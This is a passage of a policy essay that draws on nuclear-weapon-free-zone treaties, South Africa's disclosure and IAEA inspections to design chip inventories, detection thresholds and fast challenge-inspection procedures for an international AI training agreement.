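uranium-235 in highly enriched product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in low-enriched product − uranium-235 in depleted uranium

The balances for both enrichment plants showed discrepancies, probably because the operators had never carefully measured the depleted uranium, which they regarded as nearly worthless. The depleted uranium filled hundreds of cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 in total than the bomb material did.

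Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives the numbers for the pilot plant. It left about 370,600 kg of depleted uranium with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456%. The standard error of that average was 0.071 percentage points, so the uncertainty was:

370,600 kg × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg of uranium-235

Two standard deviations come to 526 kg, which matches the figure the South African operator published. That is 21 IAEA significant quantities, more than three times the number of bombs South Africa built. (Cochran's summary gives 256 kg for the same quantity, but the calculation supports the operator's figure.) Cochran put the discrepancy itself at roughly 88–105 kg, less than a fifth of the 526 kg.

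Those figures mean the balance alone could not have ruled out a hidden bomb. The team therefore also estimated how much the plant could have produced, using thousands of records of its operation, shutdowns and chemical losses. It re-examined particular periods and substantially reduced the discrepancy. In September 1993 the IAEA wrote that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made.

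Visits revealed less while the programme was still secret. In the Kalahari desert, the 1992 team saw a corrugated metal building and was told that the air force used it as a store and workshop. Stumpf later wrote that in 1987 South Africa had built a corrugated iron shed over one of two shafts for underground nuclear tests. This was almost certainly the same building. The team also visited Building 5000 at Pelindaba, which officials described as an abandoned reactor laboratory. Cochran thinks early weapons work probably took place there. After these visits, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

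That finding was correct, as far as anyone knows, because the bomb uranium was on the list. But the case shows how much depends on what an inventory has to include. The inspectors had been asked about material and installations, so a government could give a complete list of both without disclosing six bombs.

After the disclosure, the IAEA brought in weapons experts and made three longer visits between April and August 1993. The team interviewed the programme's leading staff and went to every site they asked to see, including the workshops, the storage vaults and a disused coal mine that had held the first bomb. They compared records of uranium sent to the bomb factory with records of uranium returned, and matched serial numbers on surviving parts against the logbook for each weapon. In July, inspectors watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and concrete.

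Some gaps remained. Nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first bomb or the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments. South Africa also withheld the names of its foreign suppliers. The IAEA recommended destroying the remaining archive after three months to protect weapon designs, and Kelley reports that the agency later lost its own day-to-day files on the inspections. Staff found some of these files in 2008 and shredded them.

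Measuring the highly enriched uranium in thousands of South African waste drums took until 2012 and, according to Albright, slightly increased the declared stock. The IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. By then South Africa had had an Additional Protocol for eight years.

### From voluntary disclosure to Article 6

African governments were drafting their zone treaty at the same time. A group of experts met in Harare on 5 April 1993, twelve days after de Klerk's speech, and the IAEA prepared draft verification clauses for the meeting. Negotiators completed the text at Pelindaba in June 1995.

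Article 6 of the finished treaty requires parties to declare any weapons capability, dismantle it and let inspectors verify the work, as South Africa had already done voluntarily.

Article 6 goes further than the NPT on both points where South Africa had caused difficulty. It requires governments to declare any weapons capability, and it gives inspectors the right to watch the dismantling instead of reconstructing it afterwards. But it has not really been tested, because the two African states where the IAEA has investigated weapons programmes, South Africa and Libya, both gave them up before the treaty took effect in 2009.

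The article also sets no deadline for the declaration and doesn't require a party to keep its records, two gaps that an AI agreement should avoid. A state that dismantled everything shortly before joining could argue that it had no capability left to declare. To prevent this, an AI agreement could require developers to preserve their training logs, purchase records and electricity bills from the day negotiations begin.

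### An opening inventory for chips and past runs

For AI, the opening inventory would list every chip above a certain performance and every large training run completed so far. Inspectors could check the list of chips against manufacturers' records of sales to each customer, delivery records from server builders and freight companies, and electricity suppliers' records of when a site began to draw power. If a developer declares 80,000 chips but its supplier invoiced it for 100,000, inspectors could ask it to account for the other 20,000.

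South Africa's electricity records were valuable because the plant had kept them for other purposes, years before anyone thought of inspections. Invoices and bills for AI chips have the same advantage, and because several companies hold them, a developer would have difficulty altering them all.

Past training runs are harder to verify, because a finished model fits on a small disk that a search of buildings would probably never find. Inspectors would have to reconstruct the developer's history by extending the compute ledger back to when the first chips went into service, much as the IAEA reconstructed the history of South Africa's nuclear program.

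The least valuable output would again account for most of the uncertainty. Suppose 100,000 H100s ran for a year at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP, and the developer attributes 60% of that to customers. If the customer figure is as uncertain as South Africa's depleted uranium, with a standard error of about 16%, the error is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which could hide a whole training run above the Californian threshold. Billing records probably make the figure for paying customers more accurate than that, but records of free use, internal tests and failed experiments may be much poorer.

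The inventory should also require developers to list their finished models. A developer could truthfully list every chip but leave out a powerful model it trained last year, much as South Africa listed its uranium but left out its bombs. Without this requirement, omitting the model might not be a breach.

### Where the world's AI chips are

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how well an AI agreement could account for existing chips. They divide the task into keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks.

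Their figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are in China, but their owners are not named. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

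A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked for just the largest sites. Inspectors with access to company records should be able to trace a much larger share.

Still, the unexplained remainder is large compared with what a secret run would need. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, is about 0.5% of the world's stock of 20.2 million chips. To rule out such a cluster by counting alone, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5% of that stock.

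### How small a data centre can hide

Inspectors could also search for the buildings. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and a large data centre needs conspicuous equipment to remove it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. The chips fit into roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out in satellite images.

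A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can find most unconcealed sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents but are much less likely to find smaller ones.

The evidence for this limit is thin, as the two authors acknowledge. It comes from one test, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish a boundary at 10 megawatts, and the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The physical argument about cooling makes a limit of roughly this size plausible, but intelligence agencies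 may well find smaller sites.

The test also involved operators who were not trying to hide. A government could put chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Electricity records are of limited help. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady demand. An operator can also generate its own power and leave no electricity bill. A suspicious load is therefore a reason to look more closely at a site, especially if satellite images show nothing that would explain it.

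The compute formula gives the time that a site of each size would need for a run at 40% utilisation:

| H100-equivalents | Power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

A site at the detection limit could thus exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a month, but would need more than nine months to exceed California's threshold of 10^26. In a six-month pause, it could perform about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A pause of that length on runs above 10^26 FLOP is therefore reasonably safe from any single site below the limit, but a ban on runs above 10^25 is not.

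Some proposals set even lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break that ban in a month. The proposal therefore forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, rather than relying on spotting buildings. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

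### Better algorithms and scattered chips

The times in the table assume a fixed number of operations, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace continued, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. The site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could then train it in 29 days instead of 290.

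If negotiators keep the threshold where it is, inspectors can still enforce it, but it will permit more capable models every year. If they lower it to keep pace, small, ordinary-looking buildings will soon be big enough for a training run that exceeds it. Koopmanschap and Barten identify this as one of two trends that will decide how long present methods remain useful. They don't estimate its speed, and the eight-month figure predates the large shift of compute into reinforcement learning, so any forecast is rough.

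The other trend is towards smaller and more scattered hardware. Newer chips do more work in the same space, and developers can now train one model across several sites that exchange data only occasionally. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that centres with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together. Twenty such centres have 100,000 chips, so they could in principle reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If the chips are H100s, each centre draws about 5 megawatts, half the detection limit.

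The links between the sites need not be unusual. Suppose each site sends a full set of changes for a model with 100 billion parameters every 38 minutes, as rarely as in the run that Ansari mentions, using two bytes per parameter:

(10^11 × 2 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 2,280 seconds ≈ 0.7 gigabits per second

An ordinary business connection can carry that. The traffic would be hard to pick out, particularly if the operator encrypted it.

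Scattering the run would slow it down, because the computers lose some efficiency when they communicate rarely. If the twenty sites worked at 80% of normal speed, the run would take 36 days. The operator would also need twenty buildings, twenty power connections and more staff, any of whom might reveal the project. These problems would inconvenience a determined government but not stop it, so a rule that applied only to large individual data centres would encourage this kind of evasion.

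The twenty small sites together need as many chips as one large site, or slightly more, and somebody had to make and sell those chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret buildings.

### Counting uranium and counting chips

Uranium has no good bottleneck at the start of its supply chain. Many countries have ore, and South Africa developed its own enrichment method while under international sanctions. Stumpf estimated that its whole weapons programme cost about 200 million US dollars, and thought any reasonably advanced industrial country could do such work. Uranium is also easy to divide and has no serial number. The 25 kg of uranium-235 in a significant quantity would fit in a suitcase.

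Advanced chips have to pass through far fewer hands. Koopmanschap and Barten list the main ones:

- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.
- TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the process that joins them to their memory.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory.

They judge that a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible at present and is unlikely to become so for some years. An inspectorate could therefore begin with a handful of companies, whereas the IAEA has to look for enrichment anywhere in a country. The difficulty is political, because the companies answer to only a few governments. China also makes AI chips and might not trust a count that its rivals controlled.

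Article 4 of the Treaty of Rarotonga and Article 9 of the Treaty of Pelindaba forbid parties to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states without IAEA safeguards. These rules matter because Australia, Namibia and Niger export uranium. An AI agreement could similarly require manufacturers to sell large numbers of chips only to sites that inspectors monitor, and to report each chip's serial number when it leaves the factory.

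Uranium is easier to count than AI chips for two reasons. First, it leaves traces, so a wipe sample from a workshop can reveal enrichment that ended years ago. In South Africa, a sample from an explosives test site unexpectedly contained highly enriched uranium, which inspectors traced to contamination in a shared workshop. AI chips leave no comparable evidence in a room that once held them. Second, the IAEA was already monitoring much of the world's nuclear industry while the industry was still growing, whereas 20 million AI chips are already in use and no inspectorate has registered them.

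That second problem gets easier over time with AI chips. Highly enriched uranium from 1978 is still as good for a bomb, but AI chips fail, and newer ones are several times faster. If manufacturers registered every new chip from now on, unregistered chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing capacity. Better algorithms would partly offset this by making old chips more useful.

Inspectors could check the manufacturers' figures with a balance like the one for the pilot enrichment plant. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory, the 40 million stacks delivered in a year would make 5 million chips. The chips shipped, in stock and scrapped should add up to 5 million. Scrap would probably be the least reliable figure, because some chips fail in production and factories have little reason to keep careful records of them. If inspectors knew the failure rate only to within two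 percentage points, they could not account for 100,000 of the 5 million chips. They would need to test the rejects themselves and watch the factory destroy them.

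## From a complaint to a special inspection

Suppose 100,000 chips are missing from a factory's accounts, or an employee reports a secret training run. Neither proves a breach, and someone has to decide whether the suspicion justifies sending inspectors. The zone treaties handle such suspicions through complaints procedures that can end in a special inspection. These procedures differ mainly in who can order the inspection and how long the accused state can delay it.

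### Tlatelolco before and after 1992

The oldest procedure was also the most direct. Under Article 16 of the original *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967), it had five steps:

1. A party that suspects another of a prohibited activity sends OPANAL's Council a request with its reasons. The activity may be past or imminent, and may take place in the suspected party's territory or elsewhere on its behalf.
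2. The Council "shall immediately arrange" an inspection.
3. The inspected party gives the inspectors full and free access to places and information directly connected with the suspicion. Its officials may accompany them if this causes no delay.
4. The Council sends the report to all parties, the United Nations and the Organization of American States.
5. The Council or any party can call a special session of OPANAL's General Conference to consider the report.

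The requesting state had to give reasons, but the Council did not have to find them convincing. The main restraint was that the requesting state paid for the inspection unless the Council later decided that OPANAL should. An accused party could also demand an inspection of itself, and the Council had to arrange that immediately too.

In August 1992 the General Conference took this power away from the Council. FAS, an American research group, considers this the most significant of that year's amendments. The procedure in OPANAL's amended text is:

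1. A party asks for information about an "extraordinary event or circumstance" that affects compliance.
2. If the Council agrees, the Secretary General asks the suspected party for the information and explains why. The party must cooperate promptly and fully.
3. At a party's request, the Council may ask the IAEA to consider a special inspection.
4. The IAEA decides whether to inspect.
5. OPANAL's Secretary General obtains the information that the IAEA's Board of Governors received about the inspection, and the Council passes it to all parties.

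One state's suspicion used to be enough to trigger a special inspection, but a request now needs a majority of the Council and then the approval of the IAEA's Board, most of whose members come from other regions. Alain Ponce Blancas, who works for OPANAL, explains the Board's role in *A New Era of Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, a collection edited by Kwong, Dalton and McDowall (2026). The amended Article 16 no longer covers costs, access or an accused party's right to demand an inspection.

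In the same collection, the legal scholar Monique Cormier describes the change as an efficiency measure to avoid duplicating the IAEA's work. Protecting industrial secrets may have been another motive, but the evidence for it is indirect and weaker. The *Amendment to the Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (1992) gives no reason for changing Article 16. However, it forbids anyone who receives a party's reports from disclosing them without that party's consent, and inspection results no longer go automatically to the United Nations. Its preamble welcomes the decision of Argentina, Brazil and Chile to move towards full membership. Argentina and Brazil had developed their own enrichment technology and may well have preferred IAEA inspectors to a team chosen by their neighbours.

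The amendment binds only the states that have ratified it. Seventeen had done so by 2000, according to a United Nations (2000) memorandum for that year's NPT review conference. The original Article 16 presumably still applied to the other parties.

### Rarotonga's three inspectors

Annex 4 of the Treaty of Rarotonga keeps the decision in the region. The Centre for International Law's copy gives these steps:

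1. The complaining party raises the matter with the accused party and allows it a "reasonable opportunity" to explain and resolve it.
2. If that fails, the complaining party sends the treaty's director a complaint with an account of its evidence and asks for a meeting of the Consultative Committee.
3. The committee meets as quickly as possible and hears the accused party's explanation.
4. If the committee finds "sufficient substance" in the complaint, it orders an inspection. It appoints three inspectors after consulting both sides, and none of them may be a national of either.
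5. Each party gives the inspectors full and free access to relevant information and places in its territory.
6. The inspectors report in writing, and the committee decides whether there was a breach.

The committee tries to reach consensus and, if it fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Half of the 13 parties form a quorum, so at least seven must attend, and five votes could be enough to order an inspection. The accused party may vote but has no veto. The regional organisation pays for the inspection, so a small island state can afford to bring a complaint against Australia.

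The weakness is that none of these steps has a deadline in days. Either side can also take the dispute to a meeting of the Pacific Islands Forum at any time. Cormier thinks doing so would presumably let a party avoid an inspection and leave the outcome to the region's governments.

### Pelindaba's fixed deadlines

Annex IV of the Treaty of Pelindaba is the only one of the three procedures with fixed deadlines. Its steps, in the Centre for International Law's copy, are:

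1. The complaining party raises the matter with the accused party, which has 30 days to explain and resolve it. The two sides may agree on technical visits during this time.
2. If the matter remains unresolved, the complaining party can take it to AFCONE, which gives the accused party another 45 days to explain.
3. If AFCONE finds enough substance in the complaint, it may ask the IAEA to inspect as soon as possible. AFCONE may send its own representatives with the team.
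4. Each party gives the team full and free access to whatever the inspectors consider relevant.
5. The IAEA reports its findings in writing, and AFCONE decides whether there was a breach.

AFCONE pays for the procedure. If the complaining state has abused it, AFCONE decides whether that state should pay some of the cost. The annex does not define abuse or provide any other penalty for it.

The access rule is better suited to AI than the one in Tlatelolco's 1967 text. Inspectors who enter a data centre may find that the training records are in another city and the staff in a third, so they need access to those sites too. Under the 1967 text, an accused developer would have an interest in arguing that the other sites had no direct connection with the complaint.

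### What inspectors may look for

Cormier's analysis concerns the nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines that Australia and Brazil plan to operate. The two countries' neighbours may one day want proof that these submarines carry no nuclear weapons. Ordinary safeguards, which track declared nuclear material, would not provide it.

Cormier argues that the zones' special inspections have a wider scope, since a complaint can concern any breach of the treaty. Rarotonga's inspectors must also avoid duplicating IAEA safeguards, which suggests that the negotiators intended other kinds of checks.

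Tlatelolco is more complicated because only the IAEA can now inspect. Cormier quotes the legal scholar Dan Joyner, who says the agency is "not some general FBI-like investigator". Cormier thinks a legal objection on these grounds would probably fail, because Tlatelolco's parties have expressly given the IAEA this role. But other questions would remain, including who would pay and how to include inspectors who know about weapons.

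A special inspection of submarine fuel would also contradict the arrangement Brazil is negotiating to take that fuel out of normal safeguards. Cormier considers it uncertain which rule would prevail. Australia's position is different because Rarotonga's committee could appoint inspectors even where the IAEA's powers were limited. But Australia's submarines will contain British and American secrets, so inspecting them would probably require both countries' help.

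An AI treaty that assigned inspections to an existing agency could have the same problem. Negotiators would need to check that the agency's own rules let it investigate everything the treaty bans, and that no other agreement exempts the most sensitive data centres.

Cormier also suggests that Australia or Brazil could invite an inspection of its own submarines. Tlatelolco allows any party to request an inspection, and the amended text does not rule out a party requesting one of itself. The 1967 text explicitly gave an accused party that right. Rarotonga is less clear, because its inspections follow a complaint by one state against another. A voluntary inspection would reassure neighbours and test the procedure before a real dispute. It could also lead others to expect further inspections, which the inspected state might find harder to accept as its submarine programme developed.

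### Why no zone has used its procedure

Cormier reports that no party to a zone treaty has ever invoked these procedures. Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for AI.

The most favourable explanation is that states comply because a neighbour could send inspectors. This deterrent effect is hard to test, though, and most of the parties have never shown any interest in nuclear weapons.

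A lack of serious disputes explains more, because the states with the most suspicious programmes were usually outside the treaties at the time. Argentina and Brazil became full parties to Tlatelolco only in 1994, after they had opened their programmes to each other. South Africa and Libya gave up their weapons work before Pelindaba took effect.

Some disputes also fell outside the procedures. During the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina accused Britain of bringing nuclear weapons into the zone and using a nuclear-powered submarine there for war. The historian Ryan Musto, writing in the collection by Kwong and colleagues, notes that Argentina had not ratified Tlatelolco and so could not call a special session of OPANAL. OPANAL's members disagreed about whether Britain had broken the treaty, and in 1983 they passed a resolution expressing "concern". More recently, China has said that Australia's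 submarine plan would make Rarotonga a "dead letter", but China cannot start the complaints procedure because it is not a party to the treaty.

A small neighbour would probably also consider the political consequences carefully before accusing Australia of breaking the treaty, because Australia is the largest aid donor in the Pacific. A complaint about the submarines may achieve little anyway, since the treaty allows nuclear propulsion and Fiji's prime minister has said that building them does not break it.

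Lack of capacity is a real problem but a weaker explanation. AFCONE has struggled even to collect annual reports, and Rarotonga has no permanent inspectors. These weaknesses might well cause an inspection to fail, but they would not stop a government from sending the letter that begins a complaint.

The evidence suggests that these procedures remain untested mainly because few suitable disputes have arisen, though the political consequences of complaining may also have discouraged states from raising some. Nobody yet knows whether the procedures work. Members of an AI treaty would probably test its procedure much sooner, because the most important members would be close rivals with large data centres and good reasons to suspect each other.

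### The IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectors

The IAEA has used its own power of special inspection in two countries. In 1992 Romania's new government revealed that a laboratory had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and invited the agency to investigate. The inspection went smoothly, as one would expect when a government exposes its predecessor. The inspected state therefore requested the only special inspection the IAEA has completed, which is a precedent for Cormier's proposal.

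In May 1992 North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation. IAEA samples pointed to several operations, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite images also showed two sites that seemed to hold waste from the work. Scher and colleagues cite the case as an example of intelligence leading to an inspection request.

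The IAEA asked to inspect both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the IAEA's Board declared it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The inspectors never saw the sites, but the refusal made North Korea's account much harder to believe. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty could likewise treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive violation and make the refusal itself a breach.

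The IAEA seems to have become more cautious since then. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert, and inspectors who visited the following June found particles of processed uranium there. Syria then refused further visits. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor, but it never demanded a special inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a stronger procedure. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another party's territory, and the demand succeeds unless three quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No party has ever made such a demand. The United States has repeatedly accused Russia of violating the convention, so a lack of suspicion cannot be the reason. Governments may fear retaliation, or that an inspection would find nothing and appear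 to clear the accused. Political risk is a much better explanation here than it is for the nuclear-weapon-free zones.

### Seventy-five days against a training run

Pelindaba's two periods for explanation add up to 75 days. Suppose a government complains on the day that a data centre with 100,000 H100s begins a forbidden training run, and the accused state uses all the time it has. At 40% utilisation, the chips can meanwhile perform:

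75 days × 86,400 seconds × (4 × 10^19 FLOP per second) ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

This is enough time for two complete runs of 10^26 FLOP, at about 29 days each, and more than half of a third. AFCONE could ask the IAEA for an inspection only after that time had passed. A more efficient developer could complete six runs in the same period. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which would let the same chips finish a run in about 12 days.

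Seventy-five days is slow for nuclear weapons too. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7–10 days, so it could finish a weapon well before the inspectors arrived. But the weapon would still breach the treaty when they came, and they would have something physical to look for.

Shorter deadlines help up to a point. If inspectors arrived on the sixth day, the 29-day run would be about a fifth complete and the 12-day run about half complete. A data centre with a million H100s would finish in less than three days at 40% utilisation, before any realistic procedure could get inspectors there. At the largest sites, inspectors would be investigating a run that had already finished, and the value of the inspection would depend on what evidence was left.

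### What evidence remains

| Evidence | Secret nuclear work | Secret training run |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Weapons and nuclear material emit radiation | The model is a file that fits on a small disk |
| Site | Particles can remain for years | The chips look the same as before |
| Operator's records | Useful, but inspectors can also measure the material | Essential, and easy to delete |
| Outsiders' records | Purchases, electricity, satellite images | Chip invoices, electricity, cloud bills |
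| People | Engineers and technicians | Engineers and technicians |

Investigators can even detect nuclear material without access to the site or vessel holding it. In November 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground in Sweden, and Swedish officials measured its radiation from a boat alongside. Sébastien Philippe explains in the collection by Kwong and colleagues that they detected uranium-238 and signs of neutrons consistent with weapons-grade plutonium. Sweden's defence researchers concluded that a nuclear warhead was probably in a torpedo tube, and the Soviet Union did not deny the possibility. By contrast, nobody could learn from outside a data centre what its chips had been used to train the month before, unless a meter or camera had been recording at the time.

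If a developer deletes its training logs, outsiders' records can still show that a lot of computing took place, but they are much less likely to show what it was for. Staff may know, and whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. However, Baker and colleagues point out that the success of these methods depends on how many people were involved and how loyal those people are.

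Existing law does little to preserve training logs. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) examines the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months and specified documents for ten years. Neither rule requires them to keep the exact version of the model. The required logs mostly record how people used the finished system, so no one could re-run its training from them.

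*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes how investigators could secure evidence after an incident by hashing and signing the model's parameters and training data, freezing copies of logs and settings, and recording everyone who handled the evidence. But the company usually holds the model and may have changed it before the investigators arrive. A hash made on Friday can reveal later changes to a file, but not changes made earlier that week. The paper therefore recommends signed records of which version of a model is in use.

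Under a training treaty, the records should exist before anyone complains. The power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated would probably have flagged most disguised training within a day, and the data-centre gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would hold hashes of past traffic that nobody could alter afterwards. Inspectors who arrived late could still learn a good deal from such records.

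### Challenge inspections in AI proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found challenge inspections in six of them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out the procedure most fully:

1. A party informs the accused party and the treaty's Executive Council of its concern.
2. The accused party acknowledges this within 36 hours and gives an explanation within five days.
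3. If the concern remains, the party can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, which the Council must approve by consensus.
4. The accused party admits inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call for an inspection. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
5. Inspectors whom both sides have approved carry out the inspection and pass on only what is relevant to the treaty.

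The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any party's territory. It also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips from an international airport within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but allowed five days for an explanation instead of the convention's ten, because AI development moves quickly.

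The draft's weak point is its voting rule. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. This reverses the convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. As a safeguard, the draft gives both countries their own verification programmes. Each could draw conclusions from the other's veto, but neither could enter the other's data centres without its consent.

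Searching vehicles also makes more sense for chemical weapons than for models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes. Someone could send it out of the building in about 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Guards at the gate could still stop somebody from removing chips or disks of logs, but inspectors would also need to monitor the cables.

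Physical inspections need no new technology, but inspectors cannot visit every site. Ansari cites a framework for AI audits whose most demanding level combines short-notice inspections with hardware tests and continuous monitoring. According to the framework, that level was not yet feasible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a narrower task, in which inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment on randomly chosen racks. That would be a good routine check, but investigating a complaint about a particular training run also requires access to the run's records.

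### A faster procedure for AI

A workable procedure could combine parts of all these models. It would differ from the zone treaties mainly in separating the preservation of evidence, which is cheap and reveals little, from the inspection itself. The deadlines below are rough estimates that governments would have to test in exercises.

| Time after complaint | Step | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
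| Start | A government names the site, the dates and the suspected breach, and gives its evidence | Rarotonga |
| 6 hours | The inspectorate checks that the complaint is complete and orders the preservation of records | None in the zone treaties |
| 24 hours | The accused government confirms that the developer, cloud provider and electricity supplier have stopped deleting records, and sends hashes of them | None in the zone treaties |
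| 3 days | The accused government explains what the chips were doing | Pelindaba's 75 days |
| 4 days | The inspection is approved unless the treaty's decision-making body votes to stop it | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 5 days | Inspectors enter, compare the records with the hashes and re-run random segments | Tlatelolco's 1967 text |
| 14 days | Inspectors report in writing | Rarotonga and Pelindaba |

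Twenty-four hours is tight but feasible for computing the hashes. The saved states of a very large training run might take up 60 petabytes. A storage system that reads one terabyte a second could hash them in about 17 hours, and the system Meta used to train Llama 3 could sustain about twice that speed. Smaller files, such as job schedules and chip-hour records, should be hashed first because they are the easiest to change and the most useful for finding a missing run.

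The order must also cover the cloud provider and the electricity supplier, because a developer that has hidden a run has a strong motive to destroy the evidence. A government could still warn the developer before the order arrived. Daily or weekly hashes throughout the life of the treaty would limit how much the developer could alter after a warning.

The accused government has much less time to explain itself than under Pelindaba, but it has less to find out. A developer that keeps proper records should be able to list the jobs on its chips within hours. If there is a good reason for needing longer, the inspectorate could extend the deadline for the explanation without delaying the inspection. An honest developer would lose little, because the inspectors could confirm its explanation on site.

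On the fifth day, a run on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would be about 17% complete, and the inspectors could ask the government to stop it. A run on a million chips would have finished two days earlier, so the inspectors would look for its saved states and a copy of the finished model, and would question the staff. If the chip-hours did not match the declared work and the developer could not produce the records, the treaty could require the missing hours to be counted as training, as with any other gap in the accounts.

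### Keeping competitors from abusing complaints

Governments may be tempted to misuse a procedure this fast. A government might complain to slow down a foreign company or to learn which models it was training, and domestic competitors might lobby for the complaint. The zone treaties guard against misuse in different ways. Tlatelolco made the complaining state pay for the inspection, Rarotonga requires evidence and a vote, and Pelindaba allows a state that abuses the procedure to be charged for the resulting costs.

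Charging the complaining state for lost computing time would be a weak filter against bad-faith complaints about AI training. If an H100 rents for 2 dollars an hour, stopping 100,000 of them costs about 4.8 million dollars a day. A rival might willingly pay that to gain a few weeks on a competitor, while the charge could deter a poorer country from making a justified complaint. It would be better to let the chips keep running during an inspection unless the inspectors find signs of a forbidden run. The treaty could then charge for lost time only if the complaining state had knowingly used false evidence or withheld facts that would have explained the suspicion. States should not have to pay for honest mistakes, because that would make others hesitate to report what they know.

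The preservation order can have a low threshold because it does the developer little harm. At 20 dollars per terabyte per month, keeping 60 petabytes costs about 1.2 million dollars a month, and the hashes reveal nothing about the contents. The inspection should require stronger evidence, such as a power reading, a named witness or a discrepancy in the chip accounts that the accused government has not explained. A competitor's claim that a rival's new model is suspiciously good would justify a preservation order but not an inspection.

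Any yearly limit on inspections should apply to the complaining state, not to the inspected state, as it does in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Otherwise a guilty government could ask friendly governments to use up the limit by requesting harmless inspections. Inspectors also need to be independent of the companies involved. Rarotonga excludes nationals of both sides, and an AI treaty should also exclude recent employees and shareholders of competing developers.

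An accused developer should be able, through its government, to request an inspection of itself, as accused states could under Tlatelolco's 1967 text. An honest company could then quickly answer a damaging rumour while its records were still fresh. The inspectorate would have to choose the sites and the sample of records, because a company that chose them could show inspectors a compliant data centre while the forbidden training run continued in another.

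## Private operators and their secrets

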